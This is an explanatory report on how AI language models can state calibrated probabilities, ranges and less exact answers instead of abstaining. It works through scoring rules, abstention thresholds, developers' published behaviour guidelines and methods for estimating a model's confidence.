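# Probabilities and ranges instead of "I don't know": how AI models can state uncertainty without abstaining too often

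## What does a probability tell a reader that "I don't know" does not?

Large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give false answers, and a false answer usually reads as fluently as a true one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The chatbots answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the name of an investment fund, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all of which were wrong. Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations, and they have looked for ways to make a model signal when it is unsure. One way is abstention, in which the model declines to answer. Another is for the model to answer and attach a probability that the answer is right.

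Suppose the owner of a 2014 dishwasher with a broken pump asks a model whether the pump from the 2016 version will fit. A new, correct pump costs £80. A second-hand 2016 pump costs £10, and the seller takes no returns. The model could reply "Yes, it fits", "I don't know", "It may fit, but parts sometimes vary between model years", or "Probably not. The chance is about 30%."

A confident "yes" supports buying the second-hand pump at any price below £80, which is bad advice if the answer is a guess. From "I don't know", the owner at least learns that the matter is open, but she can do nothing with it except look elsewhere. The hedge "may fit" adds very little, since it is true at both 5% and 90%. With the 30% estimate, she can calculate the average cost of trying the second-hand pump first. She pays £10 for certain and a further £80 in the 70% of cases where it fails, which comes to £66 on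 average. That is less than £80, so the gamble is worth taking even though the pump will probably not fit. If the second-hand pump cost £40, the average would rise to £96 and she should skip it. The break-even price is 30% of £80, or £24.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) makes the same point with the example of an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9, a person should carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. The forecaster doesn't need to know either loss, and someone planning an outdoor party can use the same forecast with different losses.

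### Why the model does not know

A model may say "I don't know" in four situations, and a probability helps in only some of them. The model may lack a fact that exists, as with PGGB or the pump. The question may have no answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) lists division by zero and the inverse of a singular matrix, where a formal rule excludes every candidate answer. The question may need clarifying. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give on a prescription of 5 mg/kg without mentioning the dog's weight. Finally, the model may decline because the request is harmful, whether or not it could have answered.

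In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to the generic reply because it doesn't show what to do next. A model that lacks a fact should look it up if it has a search tool, while a model facing an underspecified question should ask the user. They also define missing knowledge relative to a particular model, since one model may know a fact that another doesn't, whereas the dog's weight is missing from the question whichever model reads it. It would be strange to give the dog owner odds when asking her the dog's weight would settle the dose. For division by zero, the model should say confidently that no answer exists. A probability is a real alternative to "I don't know" when the model lacks knowledge, and the rest of this report mainly covers that case.

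Kirichenko and colleagues list six situations that call for abstention, including false premises, subjective questions and questions about events after the model's training. But in the last of these, the model can often give sensible odds even though it lacks the fact.

Researchers also define "abstention" differently. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, include refusals of harmful requests. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude those but include replies that express uncertainty or caveats, so "about 30%" might qualify. A narrower definition is more useful for comparing stated odds with not answering. Under it, a model abstains when it declines to answer because it is unsure, ideally because its chance of being right falls below a threshold that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Neither an answer with odds nor a refusal of a harmful request then counts as abstention.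 *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also argues against treating declining out of uncertainty and declining harmful requests as a single behaviour.

### Ignorance and chance

If a reader is told there is a 50% chance that a pump fits, checking the manufacturer's parts diagram would move that probability to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no extra context or training data would improve on a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin. Statisticians call the coin's kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the pump's kind epistemic. The classification depends on what one treats as knowable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance, so the aleatoric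 uncertainty would have become epistemic.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) splits epistemic uncertainty in two, according to whether more of the same data would help or only data from a different source. It disputes the usual shorthand that more data removes epistemic uncertainty, because some ignorance survives any amount of data from one source and disappears with a single observation from another. For example, a thousand more reviews by owners of the 2016 dishwasher may not reduce uncertainty about the 2014 machine.

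Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the standard definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict one another. In their example, a learner has ruled out everything except two hypotheses, that an event is certain to happen and that it is certain not to. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means how many remain. They add that conversation can change how uncertainty is classified, since an ambiguous question looks irreducibly uncertain only until the model asks what the user meant.

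For someone deciding what to do, the label probably matters less than whether an easy check would change the number. "About 30%, and the parts diagram would settle it" is a better reply than "30%" or "I don't know" because it includes that information.

### Twenty forecasts

If the pump does fit, that alone doesn't make the 30% estimate wrong. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that a single forecast can match its outcome perfectly only if it was 0% or 100%. Judging probabilities in between requires a record of forecasts and their outcomes. Here is an invented record, in which a model gave 20 owners the probability that a second-hand part would fit, and all 20 then tried the part.

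| Stated probability | Forecasts | Parts that fitted | Share that fitted | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.70 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.20 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 60% | 3.70 |

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster assigns 70% turn out true, and the same holds at every other level. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) writes this condition as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for all p. The model in the table is calibrated at 60% and at 20%. At 90% it is overconfident, because only 80% of those parts fitted. If all ten had fitted, it would have been underconfident at that level.

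Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate true claims from false ones, whatever their absolute level. One way to measure it is to pair every part that fitted with every part that did not, and count how often the fitting part had the higher probability, with ties counting as half. There are 12 × 8 = 96 pairs, and the model scores 73 out of 96, or 0.76. Researchers call this figure the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Halving all the probabilities would make the model poorly calibrated without changing its discrimination.

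A forecaster who knows only the base rate, the overall share of parts that fit, might quote 60% to all 20 owners. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 60% of the parts fitted. But the forecasts are almost useless, because an owner whose part was nearly sure to fit gets the same number as one whose part was nearly hopeless. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the equivalent case for images: with seven cats among ten pictures, a model that always outputs "cat, 70%" has no calibration error. Gopalan and Hu write that calibration "does not guarantee utility". They also note that two calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities of rain for the same day, because each one's number is an average over a different set of days. A calibrated 30% is therefore only one of the calibrated probabilities the owner could be given for the pump, but its long-run record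 makes it safe to use in the owner's sum.

### Two scores and their blind spots

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses calibration into one figure. An analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share that came true in each group, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size. For the table:

ECE = (10/20) × 0.10 + (5/20) × 0 + (5/20) × 0 = 0.05

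The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In the 90% row, the eight parts that fitted contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the two that failed contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each, for a total of 1.70. The three rows add up to 3.70, and dividing by 20 gives 0.185. Lower is better on both measures.

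The next table adds the base-rate forecaster and a third, timid forecaster, who gives every part that will fit a 57% chance of fitting and every part that will not a 43% chance.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.76 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 57% or 43% | 0.43 | 0.185 | 1.00 |

The useless forecaster scores better if ECE is the only measure. ECE does not measure discrimination, so some researchers report the Brier score beside it, as *Understanding Model Calibration* notes. Real probabilities also take many values and have to be sorted into bins, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a bin holds five forecasts of 55%, of which four came true, and five of 65%, of which two came true. The average forecast and the share that came true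 are both 60%, so the measured error is zero, although each set of five is off by 25 points.

The choice of bins is also arbitrary. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots the calibration of one set of rain forecasts with nine, ten and eleven bins, and the three plots look drastically different. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE from finite data without assumptions. Small samples make ECE even less reliable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% ten times will see eight or fewer of those predictions come true about 26% of the time, so the model's ECE of 0.05 could easily be luck. A model can also be calibrated over a whole population but miscalibrated for a subgroup, as in Gopalan and Hu's example of a disease predictor that is miscalibrated for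 patients with a particular medical history.

The Brier score does take account of discrimination, but it mixes everything together. The model and the timid forecaster tie at 0.185 with opposite faults. An owner who learned to read 57% as "yes" would never buy the wrong part from the timid forecaster, whereas no rereading of the model's numbers would make them separate the parts perfectly. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out a standard way to pull the score apart:

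Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over the forecasts. Resolution measures how far the share that came true in each row is from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is the constant forecaster's score. The model's Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.005 − 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.185. The uncertainty term is a reason not to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions. If 95% of the parts had fitted, a forecaster who always quoted 95% would have scored 0.0475 without distinguishing the parts that fitted from those that didn't.

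All these measures assume that someone can mark each claim true or false. Long replies are often partly right, so whoever marks them has to pick a cut-off for how correct a reply must be to count as true. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, see no principled way to pick it.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability it actually believes. This matters a great deal for training and testing because it removes the incentive to misreport a belief, though no scoring rule makes the belief itself accurate. Suppose a forecaster believes p and reports q. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting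 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Without the squaring, the rule would not be proper, because the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, is also proper. Dimitriadis and colleagues class plain error-counting as proper in a weaker sense, since it depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. A forecaster who believes 51% therefore expects the same score for reporting 99%.

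When the answer is a quantity, such as a distance or a date, a model can give a range and the probability that it contains the true value, for instance "between 40 and 60 km, with 80% confidence". Interval coverage, the share of such ranges that contain the true value, is the counterpart of calibration. A sound score must also penalize wide ranges, because a range from zero to infinity contains every possible distance.

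## When should a model answer, give odds or decline?

The dishwasher owner could find her break-even price because she knew what a failed pump would cost her. A model that has to choose between answering and abstaining needs a similar figure. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

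p − (1 − p)L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) credit the rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 formalized the trade-off between errors and rejections for recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. A higher threshold removes errors but also some right answers.

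The table applies the rule to ten questions, on each of which the model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Loss for an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score for answering all ten | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | +2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −30 | Abstain |

The model can expect six right answers and four wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, its expected score is 6 − 4L. The model gains 2 points at L = 1 and loses 6 at L = 3, although its knowledge is the same. At L = 0, even a wild guess is better than abstaining.

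OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is ahead by two points, but gpt-5-thinking-mini is ahead once the penalty for an error exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right answer. At L = 1, where an error loses as much as a right answer gains, they score −51 and −4 per hundred questions, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten both. That comparison is a little unfair, because the standard version of the test includes no warning of a penalty for errors.

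Researchers write the same incentive in different units. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. At t = 0.75, a model faces the same choice as one that loses 3 points for an error. Terven and colleagues give 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for an error, which makes the expected score p − t. In those units, the ten questions at L = 3 lose 1.5 points instead of 6. The units don't affect any single decision, but they matter when scores are averaged over several thresholds, because errors at L = 9 dominate the average in the original units.

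Terven and colleagues also point out that a model's average score is positive only if the share of its answers that are correct is greater than t. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that share was 22 out of 48, or 46%, just below the 50% threshold for L = 1.

### What an error costs

Outside a test, L is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit from a right one, both measured against having no answer. If the dishwasher owner acts on the answer "it fits", she saves £70 when the £10 pump fits and wastes £10 when it doesn't. L is therefore 10/70, or one seventh, and her threshold is 12.5%. With a £40 pump she would gain or lose £40, so L is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The model's 30% estimate falls between the two thresholds, so she should buy the pump at £10 but not at £40.

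The threshold should also depend on what she would do without an answer. If she can open the parts diagram in a minute, the threshold should be high, because a right answer saves her very little time and a wrong one may stop her from looking. Someone with no other source might reasonably want a 40% guess.

The harm from a wrong answer varies just as much between subjects. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. They add that an overestimate on a capacity sign is worse than a small mistake in helping a student, a difference that is lost if the same L applies to every wrong answer. They also discuss the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which awards 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and so sets the threshold at 50% for every question. They consider this arguably better than the usual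 0%, but not right for every use.

### One model, many readers

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 60 questions. It is 95% sure on 20 of them, 60% sure on another 20 and 20% sure on the last 20. The table shows the total score under four policies for readers who weigh errors differently.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 35 | 25 | 35 | 10 | −40 | −190 |
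| Answer at 60% or above | 31 | 9 | 31 | 22 | 4 | −50 |
| Answer only at 95% | 19 | 1 | 19 | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No policy is best in every column. A cautious model that answers only at 95% confidence suits readers for whom errors do serious harm, but it withholds 12 right answers at the 60% level that other readers could have used. A model that answers at 60% or above scores 60 points lower than the cautious one for the L = 9 reader.

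If the model instead gives all 60 answers with their probabilities, each reader can ignore the ones below their own threshold. The four readers then score 35, 22, 16 and 10, the best figure in each column. A model that abstains has to pick one threshold for everybody unless it knows how bad a mistake would be for the person asking. It usually doesn't know, because users rarely specify a threshold in their prompts, as Kalai and colleagues note. Even when a prompt does contain one, the model may not follow it. The same person may also need different thresholds for the same fact, such as a pharmacy's closing time on an idle afternoon and on a night when their child is ill.

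In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish generalized this argument by showing that, under mild conditions, a proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses of decision-makers with different thresholds. The Brier score is the easiest case to check. Suppose readers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each reader acts on a claim if its stated probability q is above their own threshold t. Acting on a true claim gains 1 − t, and acting on a false one loses t.

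If the claim is true, the readers with thresholds above q held back, and each missed a gain of 1 − t. If it is false, the readers with thresholds below q acted, and each lost t. The average losses are

Claim true: ∫ (1 − t) dt, from t = q to t = 1, which is (1 − q)²/2

Claim false: ∫ t dt, from t = 0 to t = q, which is q²/2

These are exactly half the Brier penalties. For a true claim stated at 70%, the readers' average loss is 0.045 and the Brier penalty is 0.09. Weighting each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)) in the same calculation gives the logarithmic score. Readers with very low or very high thresholds then count for much more, which is why the logarithmic score penalizes extreme mistakes so heavily. A false claim at 99% gets about 6.6 times the logarithmic penalty of one at 50%, but only about 3.9 times the Brier penalty.

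A forecaster that reports its actual belief therefore lets each reader make the best decision that belief allows, and has no reason to report a higher probability to bold readers or a lower one to cautious readers.

Schervish's result also explains why the model and the timid forecaster in the previous section both had a Brier score of 0.185 on the 20 second-hand parts. In the units just used, a reader with a threshold of 50% gains 6 points by following the timid forecaster and 3.5 by following the model. A reader with a threshold of 75% never acts on the timid forecaster's 57%, so gains nothing from it, but gains half a point by following the model. Averaged over all thresholds, the gains from the two forecasters are equal. Someone choosing between them should consider their own readers' thresholds, because the Brier score doesn't show how the forecasters differ at each threshold.

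All this depends on calibration. Of the ten parts that the model gave a 90% chance of fitting, only eight fit. A reader with a threshold of 85% would act on all ten forecasts, gain 1.2 points from the eight parts that fit and lose 1.7 from the two that didn't, and so would have done better to ignore the model. The overconfidence at that level hurts only readers whose thresholds fall between the true 80% and the stated 90%. A reader with a threshold of 70% would be right to act at either figure, and one with a threshold of 95% would not act at either. With calibrated forecasts nobody loses in this way, because following them is, on average, at least as good as always acting or never acting.

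### Less exact answers

A model asked when a small museum opened may be unsure of the date but still sure of the season or the year. In the invented figures below, a less exact answer is more likely to be right but is worth less when it is right. Any wrong answer loses L.

| Reply | Value if right | Chance of being right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 October 1987" | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
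| "In autumn 1987" | 0.45 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.24 | −1.44 |
| "In 1987" | 0.15 | 97% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the penalty for an error, L, rises, the best reply changes from the exact date to the season, then to the year, and only at L = 9 to "I don't know". A model that can choose only between the exact date and abstaining would abstain at L = 1, although it knows something useful. An answer worth v when right is worth giving if its probability of being right, p, is greater than L/(v + L). A vaguer answer is worth less when right, so it needs a higher probability. At L = 1, "in autumn 1987" needs more than 69%, compared with 50% for the exact date.

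The values in the table depend on the reader. "In autumn" may be enough for a visitor writing a caption but useless to someone filling in a form that requires a day. A model can address this by combining levels of precision in one reply, as in "1987, almost certainly in autumn, and possibly 12 October (about 40%)".

A short list of candidates works in a similar way, and long lists, like wide ranges, are less useful. If the model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10% to three part numbers, the list has a 90% chance of containing the right one. The dishwasher owner can then look up three numbers in the parts diagram instead of three hundred. If she has to order a pump without checking, the 90% doesn't help her and she needs the separate odds.

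Most tests ignore these possibilities. Kalai and colleagues object that marking every response right or wrong gives no credit for leaving out dubious details. To score well on such a test, a model would name the day. Their own scheme, which they describe as deliberately simple, has only right answers, errors and abstentions.

### When a number does not help

A model shouldn't give a probability when a question has no answer, such as what a number divided by zero equals. Other questions have an answer that the model can barely narrow down. OpenAI gives the example of guessing that a stranger's birthday is September 10, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Adding "0.3%" to that guess makes it no more informative than "I don't know", and somebody may copy the date without the number. Even a best guess with a 2% chance of being right is worth acting on only if an error does less than 1/49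 as much harm as a right answer does good. That can happen when a guess takes little effort to check, as when a programmer tests possible causes of a bug.

A low probability can still be useful when the claim has serious consequences. A 2% chance that a mushroom is deadly is an excellent reason not to eat it, and a reader would throw it away at a far lower probability than that. The birthday guess is uninformative because hundreds of other dates are about equally likely and no single date has special consequences. A model that is unsure of a mushroom's species should therefore give the probability of the claim that matters for the decision, that the mushroom is poisonous, even when its best guess at the species isn't worth giving.

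Stating a probability also fails if the reader uses the answer and ignores the probability. In an extreme case described by Kalai and colleagues, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, yet a reader who disregards the confidence gets only false answers. They argue that in many applications it may be better to withhold such answers. Inattentive readers weaken the case for giving odds even when the answers are fairly good. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and a reader who uses it gains 1 point if it is right and loses L points if it is wrong. A reader for whom L = 1 gains 0.2 points on average by using it. A reader for whom L = 3 should ignore it, and loses 0.6 points on average by using it anyway. If the careless L = 3 readers number more than a third of the L = 1 readers, the model would do more good on average by abstaining.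 Experiments on people are needed to find out how many readers behave like this.

False precision is a smaller problem. An estimate of "63.7%" suggests a track record good enough to distinguish it from 60%, which by a rough calculation would take about 700 forecasts at that level. Distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 100. The extra digits change the decision only for a reader whose threshold lies between 60% and 63.7%, so they rarely matter, and "about 60%" is usually the better reply.

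### The developers' written rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, a team that includes OpenAI researchers, the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking "vague". It is consistent with every L above zero in the threshold formula, so a model could comply by answering whenever it was more than 1% sure, or only when it was at least 99% sure.

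OpenAI also cites the Spec's principle that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than confidently giving information that may be incorrect. This is good advice about tone, and it favours giving odds over a bare guess. But nearly any information may be incorrect, so a model still has to decide how much doubt is worth mentioning.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, reports that in February 2025 avoiding factual errors was a user-level rule, while expressing uncertainty was only a guideline. Users have to override a user-level rule explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline, so a request for short, punchy answers might have been enough to remove the hedges. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes in carrying out a task. According to OpenAI's *Model Release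 Notes*, in August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. When a question has a false premise, correcting the question helps more than giving odds.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganization around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value: a model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document, according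 to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Another of the five values may bear more directly on whether a model should give odds or abstain. OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for the user's. A model that silently withholds every answer in which it has less than 75% confidence decides for the user how much risk to accept. Stating the odds leaves that decision to the user. OpenAI was writing about a user's wishes rather than confidence thresholds, but extending its principle to them seems natural.

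Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, treats calibration as part of honesty. Under this standard, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. A proper scoring rule rewards something similar. Unlike a ranking of outcomes, the standard counts needless hedging as a fault, as well as bluffing. More broadly, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue.

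A duty to convey the right amount of confidence doesn't determine when a model should withhold an answer. A model that is 60% sure of a drug dose can meet that duty by giving the dose with the odds, or by saying that it isn't sure enough to name one. OpenAI's ranking doesn't settle the choice either, because the better reply depends on how much harm a wrong dose would do and whether the person asking will check it before acting.

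## How can a model put a probability on a claim?

To compare its chance of being right with a threshold, a model needs an estimate of that chance. A developer can get one in six main ways: read the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, ask the model whether its answer is true, have it predict before answering whether it will be right, ask it to write its confidence as a number, count how often repeated answers agree, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. None of these methods is reliably calibrated, so the estimate usually needs correcting against a record of past answers.

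### The probability of the words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. This takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities, but some commercial services don't show them to users.

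A claim can be phrased in many ways, so its probability is the total probability of all the strings that express it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these replies have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%, and other cities get the remaining 5%, the model puts 95% on the claim that Paris is the capital, even though its most likely reply has a probability of only 50%. Adding up the phrasings works here, but Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list.

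Longer answers also get lower probabilities. Ten tokens at 90% each multiply to 35%, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 90%. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this adjustment has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. It can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nine tokens are certain and the last digit of a year has a probability of 30%, the geometric mean is still 89%.

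Token probabilities work much better on multiple-choice questions, where a single letter stands for the whole answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's largest models at the time were well calibrated on a wide range of such questions, as long as the prompt listed the lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

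On open questions, the score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the prompt. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Reasoning causes a similar problem because, as *CLSGen* (2026) notes, token probabilities don't reflect the full reasoning process. Once a model has written out a calculation that ends in 42, it may be almost certain to write "42" as its answer, however unreliable the calculation was.

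### Asking whether an answer is true

A second question can get round the problem of phrasing. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read the probabilities of the two letters. Their name for the result is P(True):

P(True) = probability of "true" / (probability of "true" + probability of "false")

If the model gives 36% to "true", 12% to "false" and the rest to other tokens, P(True) is 36/(36 + 12), or 75%. The method takes one short extra query and needs access to token probabilities. Without that access, a developer can ask the question repeatedly and calculate the share of "true" replies. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also tests this variant.

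The weakness of P(True) is that the model evaluates its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tended to judge their own answers plausible, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples with answers marked right or wrong improved the calibration.

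Showing the model several of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped. For instance, before judging whether James Monroe was the third US president, the model saw a list of five attempts in which Thomas Jefferson appeared twice. This improved its judgment considerably on short answers, but less on long ones such as computer programs. It is unlikely to help when the model has learned a false fact, since most of the attempts will probably repeat it.

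### Predicting success before answering

The model can also estimate its chances of answering correctly before it writes anything. Kadavath and colleagues call this estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". To train a model to make it, they generated 30 answers to each question and graded them. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict the label from the question alone.

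Training P(IK) requires many answers marked right or wrong and access to the model's internals. Once trained, it needs only one reading of the question, so it is useful for deciding whether to answer from memory or run a search. Adding a relevant source document to the prompt raised the score, as it should.

P(IK) was much less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. After training on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Its Brier score on LAMBADA was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. When the researchers added LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming questions to the training data, its AUROC on LAMBADA improved to 0.85 and its Brier score to 0.11.

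P(IK) measures the chance that a model will answer correctly, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four. The distinction doesn't matter to a reader who only wants a right answer.

Asking a chatbot "Do you know the answer?" is a poor substitute for a probability. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal when asked directly, but answered that it didn't know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?"

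### Asking for a number

Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes in its reply. A typical prompt, which Kim and Kang took from earlier work, is a request for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The method adds only a few tokens and works with any chatbot, including those that provide only text.

In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state how confident it was in its answers to arithmetic problems. They believed it was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language. They trained it on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with the model's success rate on that type of problem. The labels were crude, since an easy problem such as 10 × 10 would get a low confidence label if most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model.

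Lin and colleagues then tested the model on unfamiliar types of problem. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its stated numbers had a Brier score of 0.22, better than the token probabilities (0.37) and a fixed guess based on the training questions (0.34). On multiplication and division, the stated numbers scored 0.155, about the same as the fixed guess and worse than the token probabilities (0.104).

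A model states a probability by generating text, so an answer it labels "90%" does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. The figures are often too high, and they change with the wording of the prompt. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes most existing tests for using a single prompt, which ignores the effect of wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models gave more consistent figures across different prompts.

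Consistent figures can still be uninformative. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for models to rate, the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. It also changed depending on how a correct answer was written.

### Counting answers that agree

Suppose a model is asked 20 times when a small museum opened, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. It answers 1987 fourteen times, 1988 four times and 1991 twice. The share of answers that match the most common one, 14/20 or 0.70, can serve as the model's confidence in 1987.

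The answers may be whole sentences, so a program has to group them by meaning first. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and they use a second language model to check this. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" then count as the same answer.

Farquhar and colleagues summarize the groups with a figure called semantic entropy:

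semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum is over the groups. For the museum, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be zero if all 20 answers agreed and 3.00 if every answer had a different meaning. The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities, but the simple count performed about as well and needs only the text of the answers. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning, so it isn't a probability that any one of them is right. Huang and colleagues point out that measures on such different scales can't all be used directly in a calibration score.

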